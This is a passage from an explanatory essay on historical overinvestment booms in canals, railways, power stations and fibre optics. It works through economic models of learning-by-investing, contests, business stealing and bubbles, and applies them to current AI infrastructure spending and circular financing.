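10 × 2⁴ + 45 × 1.4⁴ + 45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 160 + 173 + 66 = 399.

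Demand would therefore have grown about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of actual growth. Anyone could have calculated this from figures that he and a colleague had published in 1998. In 2000, before most of the bankruptcies, Odlyzko's *Internet growth* again reported that traffic was growing by about 100% a year.

While demand grew fourfold, Odlyzko estimates that the potential capacity of long-distance fibre grew 500-fold. The amount of fibre in the ground grew about fivefold, only slightly faster than demand. The rest of the increase came from new equipment that sent many colours of light down a single strand, letting each strand carry up to 100 times as much data. Carriers could use this extra capacity only if they bought the equipment.

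### How much fibre was dark?

"Dark" fibre has no equipment connected to send light through it. Dreazen reports an estimate that carriers were using only 2.7% of the fibre they had installed. That would mean they had installed about 37 times as much fibre as they were using, though other estimates suggest a much smaller excess.

Part of the trouble is that people confused the share of fibre strands in use with the share of capacity in use. Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, reports that the investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated in 2001 that 35% of fibre was lit and that traffic filled 3% of active capacity on average. Average use never comes near 100%, because networks need spare capacity for busy periods and cable failures. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) gives the average for 1985–1990 as about 15%. Merrill Lynch's next report put the 2002 figure at 10.7%,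 this time with backup capacity included. If 15% is normal, carriers had about 1.4 times the active capacity they needed.

The share of fibre that was lit also looks less alarming when compared with past networks. OFS Fitel, a fibre manufacturer, said networks had historically lit between 30% and 60% of their fibre. The company had an interest in denying a glut, but its range makes sense. An extra strand costs little compared with digging the trench, so builders usually install enough fibre for many years.

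Carriers often swapped or leased fibre, so the same route could appear on several companies' maps. In *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, Hogendorn (2004) counted only the miles that each company owned. He found that too many companies had entered the market through swaps and leases, but not by building networks. This is good evidence that maps of the period exaggerated how many networks had been built along the same routes. It is weaker evidence about the amount of fibre, because a mile of route counts once whether the cable holds a dozen strands or several hundred.

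There was still too much fibre, at least on the routes where new companies had built. Dreazen reports that bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% in each of two years, and that most of the long-haul carriers filed for bankruptcy. Better equipment would have lowered prices anyway, but so many carriers would not have gone bankrupt if they had gotten the customers they planned for.

One of those carriers, Global Crossing, had forecast demand correctly. In a 2023 post to NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko says that the company planned its transatlantic cable on the assumption that traffic would double each year. But it wrongly expected rivals to struggle to get the special undersea fibre, ships and permits. The rivals got all three, and many of them believed the hundred-day story. Like the railway to Harrogate, Global Crossing had to share its customers with unexpected competitors.

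How long the excess lasted depends on the measure. Merrill Lynch expected average use to return to 15% by the end of 2003 or early 2004 if traffic grew by 50% a year, and in 2002 if it grew by 70%. Noam (2006) says that the industry stabilized in 2004, which fits the forecast based on 50% growth. But Odlyzko's impression in 2023 was that much of the fibre from around 2000 had never been lit, because better fibre came on the market first.

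### The five booms side by side

| Boom | What people built | Peak spending, share of GDP | Unused, cancelled or in default | Forecast and result | Time for demand to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American canals, 1830s | About 2,000 miles | – | Eight states and a territory defaulted | Profits like the Erie's; few canals came close | Never, on many routes |
| British railways, 1840s | About 4,200 miles, 1846–50 | 7.3% | Half of the miles authorized in 1844–46 not open by 1850 | Revenue at least 34% below forecast | About 11 years |
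| American railroads, 1865–73 | About 35,000 miles | Nearly 5% | A third of bonds in default | Settlers came later than lenders needed | New boom after 8 years |
| American power stations, 1970s | About half of 250 reactors ordered, and other plants | – | Nearly half of the reactors cancelled | Growth of 7% a year expected; about 2.3% followed | 27 years for a doubling expected in 10 |
| American fibre, 1996–2002 | Fibre miles up fivefold, 1997–2001 | Well under 1% | About 65% of fibre dark | Doubling every 100 days expected; every year followed | 2–4 years for active capacity; never for much of the fibre |

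The figures for canals and power stations are rougher than the others, and a dash marks a missing figure. The last column mixes several measures, so averaging it would be wrong.

Estimates of railway spending as a share of GDP vary widely because people often measure different things. The 7.3% figure for Britain is spending in 1847 alone. From 1845 to 1850, spending averaged 4.6% of GDP. In 1846, companies spent 5% of GDP on railways, but Parliament authorized them to raise share capital worth 16%. In the boom of the 1830s, investors at one point committed more than 8% of a year's GDP, but they paid in instalments, and annual spending never went much above 2%. Spending on American railroads peaked at nearly 5% of GDP and averaged about 2.5% over two decades that included slumps. GDP for this period is also uncertain, because modern scholars had to reconstruct it from fragmentary data.

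Estimates of the fibre overbuild depend on what they include. Odlyzko puts the wasted spending on American long-haul fibre at about $100 billion over several years, or about 1% of one year's GDP. Ahamed's figure of nearly 5% for the same boom covers all investment in information technology, including office computers unrelated to the fibre glut. Relative to the economy, the British railway boom was more than ten times as large as Odlyzko's fibre figure.

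### Who lost the money

Investors can lose far more in a bust than society does. According to Noam, telecommunications companies around the world built up over $1 trillion in debt, and their shares lost $4 trillion in value. The share losses are 40 times Odlyzko's estimate for American long-haul fibre, and Noam's figure being global explains only part of the difference. When a share falls from $100 to $5, the company's cables still exist, and whoever sold at $100 keeps the money that the buyer has lost. Society loses the labour and materials that went into cables nobody needed, and whatever else that labour and those materials could have produced.

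Mark Bruneau, a Boston consultant, estimated this waste by comparing what American phone and network companies spent between 1997 and 2002 with what the growth in traffic justified. He found a gap of at least $70 billion. The estimate comes from a Boston Globe report quoted in Mondaq's *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake*, a press release from a company that used the cheap fibre to sell phone calls. It is reasonably close to Odlyzko's $100 billion, though both figures depend on a judgement of how much spending would have been sensible.

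Customers gained some of what investors lost, because bandwidth prices fell by 65% a year for two years, to about an eighth of their earlier level. Carriers that came out of bankruptcy without their old debts could charge even less. A group led by Warren Buffett put $500 million into the fibre company Level 3, whose shares had fallen by more than 95%, and Level 3 began buying weaker rivals. Odlyzko points out in *What caused the telecom crash* that total revenue from telecommunications services meanwhile kept rising; the crash was among the companies that supplied the equipment.

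### Were the leftovers worth it?

Some people conclude that these booms were worth having, because investors paid for railways and cables that everyone else got to use. That may well be true of British railways.

Odlyzko's figures allow a rough test of whether Britain overbuilt its railways in the 1840s. The capital invested in them rose by £157 million between the end of 1845 and the end of 1850. The new lines took in at most £6 million in 1850, or £3.6 million after running costs of 40%. That is a return of 2.3%, when investors wanted at least 4% from shares, or £6.3 million. To make up the difference, passengers and businesses had to gain at least £2.7 million a year beyond what they paid, or 45p for every pound they spent. That seems quite likely, since trains were much faster than coaches and moved goods far more cheaply. The real gap was probably a bit smaller, because some of the money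 had gone into lines that had not yet opened. Odlyzko says it is easy to argue that the boom benefited the British economy as a whole.

Later building supports this view. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, finds that a boom in the 1860s added about as much track as the 1840s boom, so Britain had not run out of uses for railways. By 1920 Great Britain and Ireland had almost 24,000 miles of railway, although the network later shrank to less than half that.

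However, an asset can be overbuilt even if someone eventually uses it. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a network that stands idle for ten years. At 5% interest, the network has to be worth $163 million when customers arrive, or the money would have done more good elsewhere. If builders could put up an equally good network for $60 million by then, society would have done better to wait.

Most dark fibre fails this test, because newer fibre and equipment could carry so much more. The pipes laid to hold the fibre did better. In his NANOG post, Odlyzko says that carriers often laid four pipes and pulled fibre through only one, and that some carriers later used the spare pipes for newer fibre. He was asking other engineers for data on how often this happened, so the value of the spare pipes is still uncertain. Results were also mixed for nuclear power. Utilities abandoned some reactors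 halfway through construction, but many of those they finished ran for decades and supplied about a fifth of American electricity.

The harm done by the crash also has to be weighed against the value of what the boom left behind. Krugman (2025) says in *Technology Bubbles* that British railway enthusiasts were right about the technology, but that the collapse in spending after the boom still pushed the economy into a nasty recession. According to Noam, telecommunications companies halved their investment after 2000, and research and development withered. Some of that lost work would have been worth doing.

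The verdict on a boom also depends on what would have happened without it. It is unfair to compare the British railways with no railways, since people would have built many of the good lines anyway, only more slowly, or with a perfect network that nobody at the time knew how to design. Odlyzko (2016) agrees that the British system was wasteful, but argues that central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced a worse one, because the planners would have shared the investors' mistaken ideas about how the economy grew.

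## Why investment can overshoot when nobody knows how big a technology will be

Investors could have foreseen trouble in at least two of these five booms, British railways and American fibre. But even careful investors would probably have overbuilt somewhat, because nobody knows in advance how many customers a new technology will attract. Often the only way to find out is to keep building until returns fall, and by then there is already too much capacity. Several economists have built models in which booms end in busts for this reason alone, without anyone making a mistake.

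### Building to find the limit

Joseph Zeira, an economist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, laid the groundwork in *Investment as a Process of Search* (1987). He considers a firm that does not fully know how its profits depend on how much it has built, and can learn more only by investing further. Such a firm builds gradually, even if building faster would cost no more per unit, because the results of each stage help it judge the next.

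A small example shows how this can lead to overbuilding. Suppose the chance that a market is larger than n units is 1/n, so it has a 50% chance of exceeding 2 units and a 25% chance of exceeding 4. Suppose also that a unit of capacity earns as much if customers need it as it loses if they don't. In each round, builders should add capacity until the last unit has an even chance of being needed. After selling out 1 unit, they build up to 2. If those sell out, the chance that the market is larger than 4 is now (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2, so they build up to 4, and then to 8 if those sell out too. Each success doubles their median estimate of the market. If its true size is 5, they end up with 8 units, an overbuild of 60%.

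With these odds, practically every boom ends in overbuilding, by 50% on average, even though each round is as likely to fall short of demand as to exceed it. In the example, builders had too little capacity at 1, 2 and 4 units and too much only at 8. Builders stop after the first round that exceeds demand, so a historian who looks only at the end of each boom will almost always find excess capacity.

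### When growth stops

*Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes* (Zeira, 1997) applies the same idea to share prices. In the model, dividends grow at a steady rate until a date nobody knows in advance, then stay flat forever. While dividends are growing, the share price includes the value of possible further growth. The price falls as soon as investors learn that growth has ended, because they stop paying for it.

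Suppose dividends grow by 5% a year, investors want a return of 5%, and each year there is a 10% chance that growth will end for good. By Zeira's formula, the share is worth about 30 times its dividend during the growth and 20 times afterwards. Its price therefore drops by a third when growth stops, even though the company has not cut its dividend. The drop is larger when investors have good reason to be more confident that growth will continue. If the yearly chance of growth ending is only 5%, the share is worth about 40 times its dividend during the growth, and its price halves when growth stops.

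Zeira notes that share prices often remain higher after a crash than they were before the boom, which he thinks irrational speculation alone can't explain. In Chile, real share prices rose tenfold between the end of 1975 and June 1980. By early 1983 they had lost about 60% of their peak value but were still four times their starting level. Nobody knew how many new investors would enter the market after financial deregulation. Zeira makes the same claim about prices in 1929, but only for the immediate crash. By 1932, an RCA share cost barely a third of its January 1926 price. He accepts that mass psychology makes both booms and crashes bigger.

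When Zeira applies the theory to a whole economy, companies build at a steady pace and stop exactly at the limit. Share prices overshoot but physical capacity does not, so this version can't explain dark fibre. The theory can explain it only if investment comes in large steps or takes a long time to complete.

### Li's model, step by step

The model that Li applies to AI in the Federal Reserve note comes from Li's *Learning By Investing* (2007), which used it to explain the computer and internet boom of the 1990s. In the model, investment comes in yearly steps. A new technology arrives that can multiply productivity by A, but nobody knows how large A is. Companies benefit only as they install new capital, which also makes their old capital more productive. Li's example is Wal-Mart, which kept its trucks and ran them with better logistics technology.

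If capital starts at 1, output Y depends on total capital K as follows:

Y = K, when K is below K*

Y = A × K^α, when K is at or above K*

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output responds to capital alone. K* = A^(1/(1 − α)) is the capital needed to use the technology fully. Below K*, new capital both produces goods and lets the economy use more of the technology. Above K*, it only produces goods, so its return drops.

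Suppose α is 0.5 and the true A is 1.2, so K* is 1.44. With 1.21 units of capital, companies produce 1.21 units of output. That is the most that this much capital could produce, so they learn only that A is greater than 1.1. They then invest more and reach 1.69 units of capital, but output is 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 instead of 1.69. From this they can work out that A is 1.2 and that they have 17% too much capital, but they had to overshoot to learn the size of the technology.

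After each success, investors rule out values of the technology's size, A, that are now too small and scale up the probabilities of the rest. If φ(A) is the probability density of A and Φ(A) is the chance that the technology is no bigger than A, then investors who learn that A is greater than z update the density to φ(A) / (1 − Φ(z)) for A > z.

Whether investment then speeds up depends largely on the hazard rate,

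H(A) = φ(A) / (1 − Φ(A)).

The hazard rate, H(A), measures how likely companies are to reach the technology's limit with the next small step, given that they have not reached it yet. Li shows that investment accelerates if A × H(A) keeps falling, which means the hazard rate must fall by more than half each time A doubles.

The doubling example is on the borderline of Li's condition, because the hazard rate at size a is 1/a, and a × 1/a is always 1. Builders still add 1 unit, then 2, then 4. Li's condition guarantees that investment accelerates, but investment can also accelerate without it.

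Li's note gives the truncated Cauchy distribution as an example that meets the condition. This is half of a bell-shaped curve with a very long tail, φ(A) = 2 / (π[1 + (A − 1)²]) for A above 1. But the condition fails for much of this distribution:

| A | Hazard rate H(A) | A × H(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.27 |
| 2.5 | 0.52 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.29 |
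| 10 | 0.11 | 1.10 |

The last column should fall with every row, but it rises until A is about 2.5, so the condition holds only for technologies that multiply productivity by more than about 2.5. Li's 2007 simulations use a technology that multiplies it by 1.2, which is close to the total productivity growth of the 1990s.

The model can still produce a boom when the condition is not met, as those simulations show. In the main one, the hazard rate is constant, and companies initially expect the technology to raise productivity by 4% on average, though the true gain is 20%. Investment grows by about 3% a year for nine years, by which time companies expect a gain of 24%. In the tenth year they learn the true figure and cut investment by 22%. In another simulation, companies think very large gains are more likely. Their expected gain climbs to nearly 40%, and the recession is worse. But if they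 believe that every size up to a known maximum is equally likely, investment starts high and then shrinks.

The main simulation makes big booms too rare. If companies are right about the odds, a gain of 20% or more has a probability of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Li supposes that a major technology arrives once a decade, so a boom like this should happen about once in 1,500 years. For such booms to be as common as they have been, huge successes would have to be much more likely, and people would have to expect that. The simulation also gets share prices wrong. In it, the value of companies falls when the technology arrives and stays low until investment overshoots, whereas in the 1990s share prices soared. Li suggests that foreign money, which the model leaves out, helped to keep interest rates low and share prices high.

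### Why sensible builders may build too slowly

Companies in Li's 2007 model learn only from their own investments, while Barbarino and Jovanovic (2004), in *Shakeouts and Market Crashes*, let companies learn from one another. In their model, nobody knows how many customers there are, the chance that further expansion will exceed demand falls as the market grows, and capacity costs more when everyone is building at once. Each success makes investors more optimistic, and share prices rise until capacity exceeds demand. In the published version, Barbarino and Jovanovic (2007) explain that it makes sense to believe the risk falls with growth if most new markets are duds and only a few become large.

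Barbarino and Jovanovic fitted their model to American telecommunications from 1971 to 2001 and concluded that capacity had grown too slowly before the crash. Companies can build too slowly because their rivals learn from the results for free. Suppose a company expects to lose $10 million by building first in an untested region, but the result would be worth $5 million to each of four rivals. Society would gain $10 million overall if the company built, but no company will go first. In *Learning and Capacity Expansion in a New Market Under Uncertainty*, Rafael Rob had already found that companies enter new markets too slowly. Laiho, Murto and Salmi make a similar point about adopting new technologies in *Gradual Learning from Incremental Actions* (2024).

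The telecoms result is weak evidence that fibre investors were sensible, because Barbarino and Jovanovic assumed that they were. They had no evidence on how the sizes of new markets are distributed, so they inferred investors' beliefs from share prices, earnings and sales. Their estimate implies that investors saw a two-in-three chance that the market would double. If that confidence came from the false claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, Barbarino and Jovanovic would have mistaken the investors' error for reasonable optimism.

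### How good news can lower share prices

Pástor and Veronesi explain how share prices can boom and bust even when nobody overbuilds. At first, only a few small companies use a new technology. Its failure would barely affect the wider economy, so investors who own many shares don't demand much extra return for the risk. As the technology proves itself, the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt it. Everyone's wealth would then depend on how well it works, so investors can no longer avoid the risk by spreading their money. They demand a higher return, which lowers share prices.

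The share in the earlier example will pay $10 next year and is worth $200 if investors want a return of 8% and expect the payment to grow by 3% a year. Good news about the technology raises expected growth to 5%, and the share rises to $333. More good news raises expected growth to 5.5%, but widespread adoption is now likely, so investors want a return of 11%. The share falls to $182, even though all the news has been good.

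Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of a new technology, and the economy adopted it in only about 2% of them. In those cases, the share prices of companies using the technology rose and then fell steeply, on average. Across all 50,000 histories, investors earned the returns they had expected, so nobody could have profited by predicting the fall.

For the internet, Pástor and Veronesi compare the technology-heavy Nasdaq with older American share markets. In 1997, a 1% move in the older markets typically went with a 1% move in the Nasdaq. By mid-2002 it went with a 2% move, as the theory predicts when a technology's risks spread to the whole economy. They find a similar increase for American railroad shares in the 1850s. However, they infer when each technology became established partly from these same share prices, which makes the match weaker evidence for the theory. They also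 find that the boom and bust is only slightly weaker when companies choose when to adopt the technology. Gutierrez and Ready dispute this.

### What busts imply for policy

If any of these models is right, a record of busts does not show that builders should have built less. In the doubling example, suppose a government had stopped them at 4 units. The market's true size was 5, so the ban would have prevented 3 idle units and 1 useful one. But the government could not have known the true size. Averaged over all the sizes that were still possible, the ban would have prevented about 1.2 idle units and 2.8 useful ones.

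This is why Li doubts that the risk of overinvestment is enough reason to curb investment in advance. There may be other reasons to curb it, since even rational investors can ignore costs to other people. When investment collapses in Li's simulations, money moves smoothly into consumption and nobody loses a job, but in a real bust, many people who never invested in the technology lose theirs. Heidhues and Melissas (2012) also question the common argument that governments should leave investment decisions to businesses because businesses are better informed.

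### Do investors know the odds?

The main objection to these models is their assumption that investors know the true odds. Li's argument that overinvestment need not be a mistake depends explicitly on this assumption. But major technologies are rare, and it is hard to see how anyone could have learned the odds from so few cases.

Suppose the builders in the doubling example are wrong, and the chance that the market is larger than a is really 1/a². They should increase capacity by about 40% each time. If they double it instead, only a quarter of their expansions will sell out, when they expect half to. The chance that exactly one expansion in four rounds sells out is 25% if their beliefs are right and 42% if they are wrong, so they would find it hard to notice the error.

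With more cases, we can tell careful bets from overconfident ones. Careful forecasters should be pleasantly surprised about as often as they are disappointed, if we count every round and not only the last. The rail forecasts that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues studied fail this test badly because their errors were one-sided.

Another test uses share prices. Greenwood and his colleagues found that industries that had beaten the market by 150% over two years later crashed 80% of the time. If buyers lost 40% in each crash, the other 20% of industries would have to return 160% on average for buyers to break even. Returns that large would suggest that buyers had made a reasonable gamble, while much smaller returns would suggest that they had overpaid. The break-even return may be lower than 160%, because some shares rose further before they crashed.

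The British railway and fibre booms fit the learning models at first, because early passenger numbers and internet traffic gave investors good reason to become more optimistic. But investors who were learning properly would also have noticed the bad news, which was available by late 1846 for the railways and by 1998 for the internet. Uncertainty about the size of the market can explain why investors kept building after their early successes, but not why so many ignored the bad news.

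## How rivalry, credit and popular stories add to overinvestment

Some investors who kept building after the bad news may have understood it well. A railway company in 1846 could see that Britain was planning too many lines and still fear that, if it stopped building, a rival would take its passengers. In a race like this, total investment can be too high, even judged by what was known at the time, although each company is acting sensibly. Others invest too much because they misjudge their competitors, are risking someone else's money, or have been persuaded by a good story.

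### Spending to win

Economists use the word "contest" for any situation in which rivals spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize. In a simple contest, n companies compete for a prize worth V, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a company spends x and its rivals together spend R, its expected profit is

V × x / (x + R) − x.

The company should spend more until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × R / (x + R)² = 1. If all the companies spend the same amount, R is (n − 1)x and x + R is nx. Each company therefore spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend

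V × (n − 1) / n.

For a prize of $1,000 billion, the formula gives these results, in billions of dollars:

| Companies | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 |

None of the five companies can do better by changing only its own budget. If one cut its spending to $80 billion, its expected profit would fall from $40 billion to $31 billion, and if it raised its spending to $240 billion, its expected profit would fall to $33 billion. If all five halved their budgets, each would still have a 20% chance of winning, and its expected profit would rise to $120 billion. But an agreement to do this would be hard to keep, because once the others had cut back, any one company could raise its expected profit to $189 billion by spending $246 billion.

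*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes AI investment as a strategic trap of this kind, in which spending heavily is every large company's best choice whatever its rivals do. The contest differs slightly, because a company would do best to spend nothing if its rivals were already spending $1,000 billion between them. A company should therefore drop out of a race that becomes expensive enough, unless it would also lose its existing business by doing so.

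Rivalry alone does not make the industry lose money either. The five companies spend $800 billion to win $1,000 billion, for a combined profit of $200 billion, though four of the five lose everything they put in. But rivalry leaves less room for the prize to fall short of expectations. If the prize turned out to be worth only $500 billion, two companies would break even between them, while five would lose $300 billion.

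The waste depends on how strongly spending affects the odds. If luck mattered more, so that each company's chance depended on the square root of its spending, the five would spend only $400 billion. If the biggest spender always won, they would on average spend the whole $1,000 billion. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) describes AI as close to this extreme. In its model, returns rise exponentially with an AI system's skill, so companies invest as much as they can, and for most of them the investment does not pay off.

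### An estimate for AI

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) uses a more detailed contest model to estimate how far AI companies are overinvesting. Rungcharoenkitkul is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The model assumes that companies compete for a few dominant positions, that committing money early gives them a head start, and that they pay partly with debt and by taking stakes in one another. The numbers come from company accounts and disclosed deals.

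As a result, investment reaches about 1.5 times the socially efficient level under what *The AI investment race* describes as a conservative baseline. It rises to about three times the efficient level where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra sales.

The elasticity of demand affects how much of a company's gain from expanding comes from its rivals. For example, if five equal companies together sell $500 billion of computing a year and one expands its capacity by half, the industry's capacity grows by 10% and that company's share of it rises from 20% to 27%. If lower prices bring in enough new business to raise total revenue by 8%, the company gains $47 billion a year and its rivals lose $7 billion. If total revenue rises by only 2%, the company still gains $39 billion, but its rivals lose $29 billion. Its incentive to expand is almost as strong in the second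 case, though most of the gain comes out of its rivals' revenue.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that companies are racing each other. Accounts and deals show how much companies spend and who finances them, but not why they spend it. A company with a long queue of customers might build just as much as one trying to shut out a rival. Rungcharoenkitkul acknowledges this in passages quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, calling potential demand for AI "clearly vast" and making the warning conditional on "contest motives" shaping investment. The 50% is therefore best read as the excess that rivalry would cause if companies behaved like contestants, not as a measurement of idle data centres.

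The size of the excess also depends on whose benefits are counted. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* applies the same model to total AI investment of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion over 2025–30. It calculates the surplus as the industry's revenue minus its investment and debt payments. This leaves out anything customers gain beyond what they pay, which the history of fibre suggests can be a lot. Including those gains would raise the efficient level of investment and shrink the excess.

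Even so, the report's pessimistic scenario shows how rivalry and disappointment combine. In it, AI turns out to be half as productive as expected, and some of the financing arrangements between companies fail. The more the companies have invested by then, the worse they do, and the industry as a whole can end up losing money. BIS adds that shortages of chips and electricity may make this worse, because companies sign long contracts to secure future capacity and must honour them even if customers don't come.

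### Debt and circular financing

Debt can turn a disappointing investment into a chain of failures. Suppose a company owns $100 billion of AI chips and data centres, and weak revenue cuts their value to $60 billion. The company could still repay a debt of $30 billion, but if it owed $70 billion, it could not repay in full and its lenders would have to sell the equipment. AI hardware has few other uses, so the most likely buyers are other AI companies, which are also short of revenue. The sale might raise only $40 billion. Lenders would then value everyone's equipment at the lower price. A second company with similar equipment and $50 billion of debt, which had looked safe, would then owe more than its equipment was worth.

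Rungcharoenkitkul finds that these fire-sale losses grow with debt and that larger booms end in deeper busts. Companies that commit early also make a bust more likely, because they spend the money before they learn how much the technology will earn.

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that agrees to buy from it. *OpenAI's network of deals is propping up the AI boom* (The Irish Times, 2025) describes a deal in which the chip maker Nvidia could invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had also invested in CoreWeave, which borrows against Nvidia chips to supply computing to OpenAI.

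Such deals can make sense, because a supplier that believes in its customer may judge the risk better than a bank would. But if a chip maker puts $10 billion into an AI lab and the lab fails, the chip maker loses both its stake and a major customer. In Rungcharoenkitkul's analysis, one failure can spread through these links, especially when a few companies are at the centre of the network.

Circular deals may also mislead companies that build to discover the size of a market, because these companies treat sales as evidence that customers want more. If the lab spends the $10 billion on chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Anyone who treats those sales as ordinary demand will build too much, as telecoms companies did when they mistook UUNet's capacity for traffic.

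### Taking customers from rivals

Companies can also overinvest without racing for a single prize. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986), Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed that too many companies tend to enter a market when each must pay a large fixed cost and they all sell similar products. A newcomer counts every customer it wins as a gain. Society gains much less, because the newcomer takes many of those customers from existing companies, which economists call business stealing.

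Suppose a network costs $1 million to build and nothing to run, and customers will buy 8 − P million units at a price of P dollars. If each company decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given, companies will keep entering until there are seven. Each then sells 1 million units at $1 and just covers its costs. But customers and owners together do best with three networks, each selling 2 million units at $2. Going from three networks to seven makes customers $6.5 million better off and owners $9 million worse off.

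This theory fits Harrogate, where three railway lines ended up sharing one town's traffic. It is also one of the more useful theories for prediction, because high fixed costs and near-identical products are visible before anyone builds. But it predicts waste rather than a crash, since the seven networks could go on breaking even for decades. The result also weakens when newcomers offer something different, because customers value the variety, and there can then be too few companies.

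*The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (Stanford Economic Review, 2026) applies a related theory by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt to AI. A lab that overtakes the leader wins the leader's profits but ignores the leader's loss, an effect called business stealing, so labs may spend too much on getting ahead. Cheap competitors such as the Chinese company DeepSeek shorten the time a leader can enjoy its profits, which might discourage labs from racing or push them to race harder to stay in front. In Aghion and Howitt's original model, innovators also ignore the help they give to later innovators, and this can outweigh business stealing and leave research too low overall.

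### Underestimating the competition

In all these models, companies judge their rivals correctly. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether people do. Volunteers in groups of 12 to 16 each chose privately whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful entrants. The successful entrants shared $50, with higher ranks getting more. Every other entrant lost $10, and anyone who stayed out neither won nor lost.

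If there was room for four winners, nine entrants would earn nothing on average, because the five losers would give up a total of $50, the same amount that the winners received. With eleven entrants, the group would lose $20 in total. Camerer and Lovallo ranked the entrants at random in some rounds and, in others, by their scores on puzzles or a trivia quiz that the participants took after deciding whether to enter.

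More people entered when skill determined the ranking than when chance did. The difference was greatest in groups whose members had volunteered after hearing that skill at trivia would help them earn money. Entrants in those groups lost money on average. Many expected the market to be so crowded that entrants as a group would lose money, but they entered anyway because they expected to beat the others. Camerer and Lovallo think these entrants forgot that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason.

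Founders of technology companies select themselves in much the same way, so the finding is plausible outside the laboratory. But the experiment can't show how large the effect is among real companies. Its stakes were small, and players did not learn their rankings between rounds, while a real company sees its results and can leave the market.

Shipping provides evidence from investors with far more at stake. Robin Greenwood, a co-author of the study of industry crashes, wrote *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015) with Samuel Hanson. It covers the period from 1976 to 2011 for dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as coal, grain and iron ore. When trade picks up, the ships in service earn a great deal, so owners pay more for used ships and order new ones. As with condominiums, the new supply takes a year or more to arrive, so too many ships are delivered at once and earnings fall.

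Greenwood and Hanson found that shipowners who bought when earnings were high later earned low returns. They attribute this to owners expecting strong demand to last longer than it does and underestimating how many ships their rivals will order. Even modest errors can produce large swings. Suppose 50 owners together need 100 new ships, or two each. If each owner assumes that every rival will order half as many ships as it does, and orders enough to bring the expected total to 100, each will order about four, and the fleet will grow by nearly 200.

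Unlike the AI companies in Rungcharoenkitkul's model, a shipowner has no hope of capturing the whole market, so this excess looks much more like a mistake than a gamble on winning. It is also evidence that excess can be recognised in advance, because owners could see the high earnings and the orders in the shipyards before returns fell. A similar test might work for other industries where capacity takes years to build, including power stations and data centres. However, 35 years contain only a few shipping cycles, and the rule can only identify when investment in an existing industry has gone too far. It can't predict which new technology will boom. *Toward a new AI winter?* uses a model to derive a similar pattern for technologies in general, in which each rush to meet recovering demand tends to be larger than the last, but it has no record like the shipowners' to check this result against.

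### Easy money and easy trading

Companies can overbuild on a large scale only if someone finances them. In *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of a history of financial bubbles, Quinn and Turner (2020) compare a bubble to a fire. A fire needs oxygen, fuel and heat, and they argue that a bubble needs an asset that people can easily buy and sell, plenty of money and credit, and speculation, meaning buying in the hope of reselling at a higher price. A new technology or a government policy provides the spark.

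Credit matters partly because it lets people take risks that others bear. Consider an investment that costs $110 and has an even chance of paying $200 or nothing. On average it loses $10, so nobody should make it with their own money. But a buyer who puts in $10 and borrows the other $100 would either gain $90 or lose $10, for an average gain of $40 (ignoring interest). If the investment fails, the lender loses the other $100. Banks that are lending other people's money may not check such loans carefully.

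Low interest rates also push people out of safe investments. Quinn and Turner cite Walter Bagehot, the Victorian editor of *The Economist*, who joked that the typical Englishman would sooner put his savings into a canal to Kamchatka than accept 2% interest.

Sceptics struggle to stop a bubble. An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can borrow it, sell it and hope to buy it back for less, but there is no limit to the possible loss if the price keeps rising. Some professionals prefer to buy shares they know are overpriced, planning to sell before the crash. The high prices then let companies raise money cheaply and build. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that AI booms supported by high valuations can be rational but fragile.

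Quinn and Turner base their theory on 12 episodes. In each, many new companies or securities came to market, and prices at least doubled in under three years and then fell by at least half within three years. A technology was behind four of the episodes: railways in the 1840s, bicycles in the 1890s, cars, radio and electricity in the 1920s, and the internet in the 1990s. Financial crises followed the railway and 1920s bubbles, but not the bicycle or internet bubbles. They find that the damage from a bubble depends heavily on whether banks are exposed to it.

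Their theory is more useful for ruling bubbles out than for forecasting them. Cleveland, for example, had no stock exchange, so an arc-lamp bubble was unlikely there, however excited people were about the technology. They argue that no bubble can form without all three conditions, and that the three conditions plus a spark are enough to produce one. Their 12 bubbles can support only the first claim, because they chose every case for its crash. They also acknowledge that applying the theory takes judgement, since no neat set of measurements shows when there is enough credit or speculation.

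### A story people can invest in

Goldfarb and Kirsch did include technologies that had no bubble, which makes their theory easier to test. A press release from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, where both teach, lists their four proposed causes of bubbles (*New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash*, 2019).

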